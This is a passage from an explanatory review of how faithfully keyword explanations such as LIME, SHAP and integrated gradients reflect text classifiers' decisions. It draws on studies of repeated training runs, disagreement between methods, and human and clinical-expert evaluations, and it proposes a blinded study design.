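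These changes can be correct, since a faithful explanation should differ when two models reach their decisions differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some versions used syntax, while others used a strategy similar to a bag of words.

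A text may also contain several words that each support the same label, as Zafar and colleagues suggest of words of praise in a positive review. An experiment that left classifiers little choice of words fits this idea. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained transformers on ten-word sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. The 100 versions they compared were always right, and their explanations were nearly identical, with high relevance only for the name. On real texts, explanations were less consistent for news and opinion articles than for abstracts in astrophysics and mathematics, which the researchers attribute to the more distinctive vocabulary of the abstracts. Much of the variation in explanations between training runs may therefore reflect real differences between the classifiers,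 although none of these studies measures how much.

Another training run might have produced a classifier that used other words. This doesn't matter to a customer who asks why a shop's current program labelled a review negative, but it does matter to anyone who wants to describe what this type of classifier learns from a set of texts. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends that explanations combined from several models include a measure of uncertainty, such as how often each feature ranked among the top ones.

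### A hundred classifiers for web registers

A group at the University of Turku made such a count part of the extraction itself. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, studied registers, which are kinds of text such as narratives, how-to guides and song lyrics. They used 38,760 English web documents from eight classes and repeated the following steps 100 times:

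1. Randomly assign two thirds of the documents to training and one third to testing.
2. Fine-tune XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, on the training documents.
3. Apply integrated gradients to the test documents that the classifier labelled correctly, and keep the 20 highest-scoring words from each.
4. Average each word's scores within each class.

The researchers then dropped every word that appeared in 60% or fewer of the runs and ranked the rest by average score. The resulting lists look sensible. "Question", "faq", "forum" and "answer" lead the list for Interactive Discussion, and "how", "recipe" and "recipes" lead the one for How-to. On average, 82 of the top 100 keywords for a class did not appear in the lists for other classes.

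No word passed the threshold for the class Spoken. The classifiers recognised this class poorly, with an average F1 score of 26% that varied greatly between runs. Only correctly labelled documents contributed words, so some runs supplied very few. The empty list therefore doesn't show that the classifiers used no consistent cues for spoken texts, though it is less misleading than a list of accidental words would have been.

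The expanded version, *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022), raised the threshold to 70%. Without this filter, the highest-scoring words for Informational Description were "lollies", "verdant", "especially" and "endorsing", each of which came up in only one run. "Abstract", which came up in 98% of runs, ranked only 45th. To find 100 stable words for a class, the researchers had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

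They see this as evidence that the attributions are unstable, but both the classifiers and the documents changed from run to run. A word that occurs in only two How-to texts will be absent from the test texts of that class in about 44 of 100 runs, so it would fail the 60% threshold even if every classifier relied heavily on it. The filter therefore favours frequent words, which is reasonable for describing a class but can hide a rare word that decides particular cases.

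The 2022 version also introduced three measures of keyword quality. It compared the transformer's keywords with those from a linear classifier, also trained 100 times, and with words that have high TF-IDF values in each class.

| Source of the keywords | Keywords unique to one class | Share of a class's keywords found in its average document | How much lower this share is in other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
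| Transformer with integrated gradients | 83% | 10.1% | 44% |
| Linear classifier | 91% | 10.5% | 40% |
| TF-IDF | 30% | 10.4% | 44% |

With 100 keywords per class from the transformer, an average document contains about ten keywords from its own class and between five and six from another. The methods differ little except in the first column, where the linear classifier does best. Its keywords were also more stable, appearing in 92% of runs on average, compared with 74% for the transformer's. The researchers chose the settings for their own method partly by these measures, which gives it some advantage.

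All three measures use only the keywords and the labelled texts, so, like keyness, they show how well the words describe the classes, not whether XLM-R used them.

### Why "kardashians" was stable

In the 2021 version, "kardashians" ranked seventh for Narrative and came up in 76% of runs. Other keywords for this class included "bundesliga", "nba" and "ufc". A register is a way of using language and isn't tied to a topic, so a text about the Kardashians could be a story or an opinion piece. The name is probably on the list because the Narrative texts in this collection include celebrity news.

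Repeated training can filter out chance effects of a single split, but it cannot remove such a topic bias, because all 100 runs used the same collection. Any two training sets shared about two thirds of their documents. If most texts about the Kardashians in the collection are narratives, this will be true of nearly every random split.

The keyword "Kardashian" may still correctly reflect what the classifiers learned, and may even be a useful cue if celebrity names are typical of narratives elsewhere on the web. To find out whether it causes errors, one could replace it with another name in opinion pieces about the family and see whether the classifiers change the label. The Turku researchers present their method as a way to find potential biases, and this word is a good candidate for such a test. So are "psalm" and "bible" in the lists for Opinion, since a neutral article about the Bible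 would contain them too.

"Kardashians" is missing from the top 15 for Narrative in the 2022 version, although 76% would have passed the new threshold. The two versions share seven of the 15 words for Narrative, 13 for Interactive Discussion, and four for Lyrical. Even a list based on 100 training runs can therefore change considerably when the researchers adjust the procedure.

### Different methods on one classifier

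In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients and three related methods on five datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average was 0.43 for an LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. At 0.11, two methods agree on the order of about 55% of pairs, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. The measure is strict because it counts pairs of unimportant words as much as pairs of important ones.

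But agreement is often low even at the top of the list. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared only the most important words according to LIME, SHAP and each type of classifier's built-in measure, such as a linear classifier's weights or BERT's attention. For a positive review of a burrito restaurant, the top ten words by BERT's attention included "ingredients", "relatively" and "quick", while LIME's top ten for BERT included "watch", "limited" and "hot". Only "enough" was on both lists. Across the datasets, agreement between methods was not much higher for the single most important word than for longer lists.

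For the linear classifier, five of LIME's ten words were also among the ten with the largest weights in the review. LIME was at a disadvantage because this classifier returned only labels. The researchers converted the labels to scores of 0.999 and 0.001, so LIME could not detect a change too small to reverse the label.

Lai and colleagues also compared different classifiers and found that they did not always share more keywords when they gave a text the same label than when they disagreed. Thackshanaramana (2026) similarly found in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* that models with identical predictions could have quite different important features, especially when one was linear and the other used decision trees. LIME made classifiers look more alike than their built-in measures did. Lai and colleagues think this is because LIME uses only a classifier's predictions, not its internal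 workings.

Methods can also differ in how many words they mark as important. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a transformer that detects toxic comments. They report that SHAP concentrated on a few explicit words, such as insults, while integrated gradients spread the scores over more of the text. The evidence for this contrast is thin because they print different comments for the two methods. The SHAP examples are a toxic comment and one that the classifier wrongly labelled toxic, while the integrated gradients example is a harmless comment, which may have had no insult to concentrate on. Applying both methods to the same comments would show how much of the difference comes from the methods.

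Two methods are likely to give somewhat different scores even if both work as intended. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces this disagreement to mathematical choices, such as the baseline and what it means for a feature to be absent. A user who wants to know what happens when a particular word is missing therefore has to choose a method that fits that question.

### Agreement without faithfulness

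KeyBERT with a fixed encoder would return the same keywords after every training run, because it doesn't use the classifier. Different attribution methods or training runs can also produce matching keywords for reasons that have little to do with the classifier's decision.

Keywords can also recur because part of the transformer stays the same. Zafar and colleagues compared each trained classifier with a version whose classification layers contained random values. With plain gradients, the top words of the two versions overlapped by 69%, as much as those of two trained versions. With integrated gradients, the overlap was 50%, compared with 56% between trained versions. For a headline about falling Nokia shares, plain gradients gave the trained and random versions the same eight top items, including a comma, a full stop and "friday". Both versions contain the same underlying language model,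 so the method may have correctly detected its influence, but these words cannot show what the classifier learned about good and bad financial news. SHAP did better on this test, with an overlap of 29% for the random version and 65% between trained versions, so its lists evidently depended more on what the classifier had learned.

Explanations from different models can agree even when no word in the text could be the correct answer. In a second experiment, Loncour and colleagues kept "John" in one class and replaced it with a random word in the other. The only reliable sign of the second class was the absence of "John", which cannot appear in a keyword list. Each model's scores still correlated at about 0.7 with the average of the other models, while random scores would have given about 0. The highest scores tended to go to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and near the replaced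 word. Someone who saw the same words score highly across models could easily mistake them for the reason for the models' decisions.

Methods can also agree because they work in similar ways. For DistilBERT on film reviews, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.55 with a version of SHAP derived from it, but 0.11 with LIME. Similar methods can make the same mistakes, so their agreement only weakly confirms the keywords. For example, LIME and SHAP both miss "good" in "not good".

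Neely and colleagues reject agreement between rankings as a measure of quality unless the correct ranking is available. They add that several rankings may be equally faithful, because each captures only part of what the model does. In 2021 they recommended diagnostic tests instead. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), they suggested trying various methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition. That would be a way to choose plausible keywords, but it could favour them over faithful ones.

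Tests of faithfulness do not always settle a disagreement either. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Testing a specific claim about a word is often easier. For the burrito review, one could replace "ingredients", "limited" and "enough", separately and together, and run BERT again each time. The results would be better evidence of what BERT used than a list of keywords from a third method.

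## What readers and domain experts can judge

Neely and colleagues' suggestion that people compare explanations with their own intuition is only one way to use human judgement. Researchers have given people four main tasks:

| Task | Question for the participants | What good results show |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Do these words look like sensible reasons? | The keywords are plausible |
| Guessing the output | Which label did the classifier choose? | The keywords convey the label |
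| Choosing a model | Which of two classifiers is better? | The keywords reveal a difference in quality |
| Finding errors | Is the classifier's label correct? | The keywords help people to correct it |

Ratings cannot test faithfulness because they depend on the participant's opinion, not on the classifier. The other tasks have answers that researchers can check, but participants may find those answers without learning which words the classifier used.

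People in rating tasks mostly prefer vocabulary that fits the subject. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, showed 42 people four explanations for the label of a film review and asked which they trusted most. Of the 39 who gave a valid answer, 27 chose words from a logistic regression that imitated the classifier across all reviews, and 2 chose LIME's words for that particular review. Some who preferred a third method, a decision tree, praised its words as "really related to the movie".

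People also reject words that a classifier may well have used. Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2018), in *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects*, deleted words one at a time to find which ones moved the classification of Swedish news articles towards "politics" or "social issues". They then asked 24 people without special training to sort the 28 most influential words into the two classes. The majority disagreed with the classifier about six words, including "Japan" and "light", which the classifier counted towards politics. With only 178 articles to learn from, the classifier could easily have picked up accidental cues, so these words may be as faithful as the puzzling ones in Qu and colleagues' linear classifiers.

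### Guessing the label

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) tested whether keywords that do well in deletion tests also help people. A small neural network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and newsgroup posts as coming from an atheism or a Christianity group. Crowdworkers saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's label, knowing that the network could be wrong. The study collected 8,100 guesses from 445 workers for the reviews and 7,200 guesses from 406 workers for the posts.

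| Source of the highlighted words | Share of a review's words to delete before the label changes | Correct guesses for reviews | Correct guesses for posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68% | 52% | 62% |
| LIME with 500 altered copies | 20% | 80% | 74% |
| LIME with 5,000 altered copies | 7% | 85% | 76% |
| Deleting each word in turn | 6% | 87% | 74% |
| Gradients | 6% | 85% | 79% |

Both measures clearly separated random words from the rest. For individual texts, however, the deletion score was a poor predictor of whether people would guess correctly. Nguyen describes the correlations as moderate, but for film reviews they were only between 0.15 and 0.37 when the score was based on the fall in probability. For one group of correctly labelled newsgroup posts, the correlation was −0.16, so better deletion scores went with slightly worse guesses.

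For example, the network assigned one post from the atheism group to Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "seminary" and "question", which were more common in the Christianity group, and deleting a few of them changed the label. The workers couldn't have known that "thank" pointed to Christianity, so they guessed atheism. The keywords therefore failed the human test, although they were probably faithful.

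The network's mistakes are the most informative cases, because people who judge only the text will guess the network's label incorrectly. When the network had called a positive film review negative, people guessed its label correctly 35% of the time with ten random words highlighted, and 78% of the time when the highlighted words were chosen by deleting each word in turn. The keywords therefore gave people information about the network that they did not get from the review.

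That information may be no more than the label itself. A program could look up the classifier's label and highlight the words in the text that suit it best, without testing any of them or examining how the classifier works. For the headphones review, it would highlight "died" if the label was negative and "great" if it was positive. Nearly everyone would still guess the label correctly from the highlighted words.

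A stricter test is whether readers can use an explanation to predict what the classifier would do if the text were different. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses language models instead of people to make these predictions. Two of the models made exactly the same prediction 53% of the time when the explanation was a chain of reasoning, but only 29% to 36% of the time when it was a description of word or sentence scores. The models answered in free text, so some of the disagreement may be only in wording. Even so, the test's results can depend on who makes the predictions.

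### Choosing a model and correcting its mistakes

A method that helps with one task may be useless for another. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, compared nine methods, including two that chose words or phrases at random. They used Amazon reviews, which 367 crowdworkers judged, and abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics and physics, which 121 graduates and postgraduate students judged. Each method supplied up to three words or phrases for a label, and the participants did three tasks:

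- They saw the same text with highlights from two networks and chose the more reasonable network. One of the two was less accurate, with an F1 score of 81% instead of 90% for the reviews.
- They saw only the keywords and guessed the class of the text. The network had been very confident about its label.
- They saw the network's label, its probabilities, and keywords for and against the label, and guessed the true class. The network had been uncertain.

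Correct answers earned 1 point if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, and wrong answers lost the same amounts. The table shows the average scores.

| Task | Texts | Random words | LIME | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better network | Reviews | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| | Abstracts | −0.11 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Guessing the class from keywords | Reviews | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| | Abstracts | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
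| Correcting uncertain labels | Reviews | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| | Abstracts | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.17 |

LIME's keywords were the best at conveying the label, but for reviews they were no better than random words at showing which network was worse, and no method did significantly better than chance. Three people answered each question about a review, and they hardly agreed on which network was worse. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.05, compared with 0.37 for guessing the class and 0.50 for correcting labels.

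The crowdworkers in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment were good at choosing between two newsgroup classifiers, but their task was probably easier, because words such as "Posting" showed which classifier was worse. The weaker network for Amazon reviews had stopped training after one pass through the data instead of eight, and it may have relied on similar words to the better one. Poor results on the Amazon task are therefore weak evidence that the keywords were unfaithful. Participants also tended to prefer the network with more highlighted phrases, although the number of phrases has nothing to do with a network's quality.

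Faithful keywords don't necessarily help people correct mistakes, either. If a classifier mislabels a text because of a few misleading words, showing those words can make the mistake look reasonable. On reviews that the network mislabeled with low confidence, every method scored between −0.40 and −0.55, meaning people usually got the class wrong too. The keywords were probably not the main reason, since random words scored −0.43. Participants could not see the review, but they could see the network's label and may just have followed it.

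Löfström and colleagues see a risk that keywords persuade people to accept a wrong label. They showed six Swedish news articles to three senior media researchers and three employees of a media company. For the two articles with confident but wrong labels, the experts' own coding differed from the original coding in 5 of 12 cases, compared with 1 of 12 for two articles with correct labels. The study cannot establish that the keywords caused this difference, because it had no comparison group of experts who coded the articles without seeing the keywords, and an article that misleads a classifier may also be difficult for people.

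### How highlighting distorts the message

Programs often highlight keywords in the text, with a stronger colour for a higher score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read these colours as intended. They coloured the words of 150 sentences from online reviews at random and showed them to 50 crowdworkers. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Only the colours gave any information about a word's importance, so ideally nothing else would have affected the ratings.

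Colour had the strongest effect on ratings, but ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and were lower in longer sentences. Words that express a strong sentiment got higher ratings too, probably because participants confused what influenced the model with what would have influenced them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

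Word length also distorted the ratings in a German study with 25 people and in an English study with 60 people that coloured words by their integrated gradients scores instead of at random. A word's position in the sentence had a significant effect only in the German study. Showing the scores as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length, which fits Schuff and colleagues' suggestion that long words seem important because they cover a larger coloured area. If the headphones review showed "but" and "returned" in the same colour, readers would probably think "returned" was more important, although the shop's classifier treats the two words alike.

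Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to readers. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the experiment with 100 crowdworkers and sentences from Wikipedia, and again found an effect of word length. When the colours were random, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase had the opposite effect. With real SHAP scores, neighbours still influenced the ratings, but within phrases the influence now came from the word on the right. The exact pattern is therefore uncertain, and Jacovi and colleagues present their result as proof that such distortions exist, not as a rule for every text.

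A faithful explanation can still mislead readers, and a poor result in a human test may be due to how the explanation was displayed. A plain list or a bar chart at least avoids misleading readers through the size of the coloured area.

### Texts that only specialists can judge

Anyone can see that "Posting" is a strange reason to assign a text to atheism, but few people without medical training could say whether "hydronephrosis" is a good reason to predict a long hospital stay for a patient with kidney stones. It may well be, since hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that a blocked urinary tract can cause. Miok and colleagues add that clinical notes are full of shorthand, numbers and multi-word terms, which can lose their meaning when a method scores each word separately.

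A specialist can recognise an abbreviation, notice that a symptom belongs to a different disease, or see that a word comes from a standard form. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that a system for assigning medical codes to hospital notes was more accurate than human coders, but using it with current explanation methods still required the coders' expertise.

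Specialists compare the keywords with their own reasoning. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), 14 clinicians said that the words LIME highlighted in hospital admission notes matched how they thought. One welcomed "cardiac" and "received CPR" because "my brain thinks those are important too". Several disliked highlights on "of" and "with", which one called random. Highlighting "of" was a fault in LIME unless the classifier did use the word, in which case the classifier itself may be faulty. Clinicians can't tell which is true from the highlights, but deleting "of" and running the classifier again might show whether it used the word.

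The same preference appears outside text classification. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study by Bienefeld and colleagues in which 112 clinicians and developers assessed a program that warns of a complication after a brain haemorrhage. The developers wanted to understand the model, while the clinicians wanted explanations that made clinical sense.

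Designing explanations around this preference can make them depend less directly on the classifier. *CHiRPE* (2026), a system that looks for signs of psychosis risk in interviews, supplements SHAP's word scores with formats developed with clinicians. One format shows the sentence with the highest average SHAP score, so it still depends directly on the classifier. Another is a short narrative written by a separate language model, which may be easier to read but could add reasons the classifier never used.

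### What expert approval establishes

In three studies of hospital records, experts compared explanations. Each study shows a different reason why their approval of keywords does not establish that those keywords explain a classifier's decision.

In *Text Classification Model Explainability for Keyword Extraction*, Reunamo, Peltonen and colleagues wanted to give nurses a quick overview of a patient's stay. They trained a network to predict which of 408 headings a paragraph of nursing notes belonged under, and used LIME to extract keywords from each paragraph. For comparison, they also extracted keywords with a text-only method based on embeddings. Two experts with a nursing background independently rated the keyword summaries from both methods for 40 stays, without knowing which method had produced which, and a third settled their disagreements. The experts rated 55% of the LIME summaries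 as adequate, compared with 22.5% of the text-only summaries. The paper doesn't report how often the first two experts agreed.

This is good evidence that LIME's keywords made better summaries. But the experts judged how well the keywords described the patient's care, not why the network had chosen a heading. Reunamo and colleagues also selected words by the size of their LIME score, ignoring its sign, so the summaries could include words that had counted against the heading. Such a word may be useful in a summary, but it would mislead readers if it were listed as a reason for choosing the heading.

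In TT-XAI, the experts assessed reasons given by a language model, not by the classifier. Miok and colleagues had the model explain the long hospital stays of ten patients, once from the discharge summary alone and once with extracted key phrases added. Another language model condensed each explanation into at most three bullet points. Three medical specialists rated the bullet points from 1 to 5 for clarity and clinical usefulness, without knowing which version they came from.

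| | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Specialist 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary only | 2.73 | 1.55 | 3.45 | 2.58 |
| Summary and key phrases | 3.11 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.15 |

Most of the difference comes from the second specialist. The averages of the other two are 3.09 and 3.22, and the third slightly preferred the version without key phrases. Miok and colleagues do not report a measure of agreement. Even a unanimous preference would have shown only that key phrases help a language model write clearer explanations, because a separate classifier predicted the long stays.

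*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach and colleagues, 2018) compared four methods of choosing words from a discharge summary to explain its diagnosis and procedure codes. In the first, a neural network assigned the codes, and its attention weights were used to pick the four most important consecutive words for each code. The other three methods also chose four words each. Two used different classifiers, and the third used no classifier and chose the words most similar to the code's official description. A physician read the snippets for 100 codes, with a few words of context, and marked those that adequately explained why the code was there.

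| Source of the snippet | Marked "informative" | Marked "highly informative" |
|---|---|---|
| The network's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Another neural network | 36 | 13 |

The snippets chosen without a classifier did as well as the network's own. They had some advantage, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the cases, about 12%, where no words matched the description. Only one physician judged the snippets, and others might have disagreed. But the result is what one would expect if the physician was judging whether the text supported the code. A snippet can be excellent evidence for a diagnosis even if it played no part in the classifier's decision.

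Later work on medical coding continues to use this kind of judgement. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022) had annotators rate snippets from "highly informative" to "irrelevant" to choose between two explanation methods. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) uses notes in which the evidence for each code is marked, and correctly calls its comparison an evaluation of plausibility.

Asking experts directly about faithfulness does not solve the problem. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which uses patients' measurements over time rather than text, clinicians compared 50 pairs of explanations and judged which was more faithful. Their agreement was slightly below chance (Fleiss' kappa = −0.06). One rater called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie, while another called none a tie. The raters could look at the patient's data, but they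 could not tell from those data how the model used them.

Experts' criticism of a keyword list is more informative than their approval. If an expert notices a hospital's name or a meaningless abbreviation, it is worth testing, whether the fault lies in the classifier or in the explanation. When all the keywords seem sensible, the expert still cannot tell from the list whether the classifier used them.

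### A blinded test with keywords from another model

Experts could contribute more if a study included keywords that are known to be wrong for the classifier in question. Parts of such a design already exist. Reunamo and colleagues hid the source of the keywords from their experts, and Mullenbach and colleagues mixed snippets from several sources. In a further experiment with film reviews, Nguyen secretly replaced some of the ten highlighted words with random ones. Correct guesses fell from 86% to 80% with two replacements and to 65% with eight, so people did respond to the quality of the keywords. A complete study could combine these ideas:

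1. Choose documents to which two different classifiers gave the same label, including some that both got wrong.
2. Prepare three lists of equal length for each document: the keywords for the classifier under study, the keywords that the same method extracts for the other classifier, and random words from the document that resemble the real keywords in length and type.
3. Show all lists in the same plain format and in random order, without naming their source.
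4. Have several experts rate the lists independently, and measure their agreement before they discuss any of them.
5. With new documents, show each expert only one of the three lists and ask how the classifier under study would label several altered versions of the text. Then run the classifier on those versions to see who was right.

If random words rate as high as the real keywords, the experts may be approving any technical vocabulary. If the real keywords rate higher than random words but no higher than the other classifier's keywords, the ratings are weak evidence about this classifier. The keywords could still be right, because both classifiers might rely on the same words. Only the last step tests whether the keywords help people understand what this classifier does.

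Of the two versions of the shop's program, one responds to "but" or "returned" and the other to "died" or "returned". Most readers would probably rate "died, returned" higher than "but, returned", whichever version the shop uses. If the review were changed to "The headphones sound great, and the battery died after two days. I sent them back", the first version would label it positive and the second negative. Readers who had seen the list for the version in use could predict its label, while those who had seen the other list would probably get it wrong.

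Experts are also well suited to writing the altered texts. A urologist could replace a term in a discharge summary with a true synonym, or a serious finding with a harmless one, while keeping the rest of the note medically consistent.
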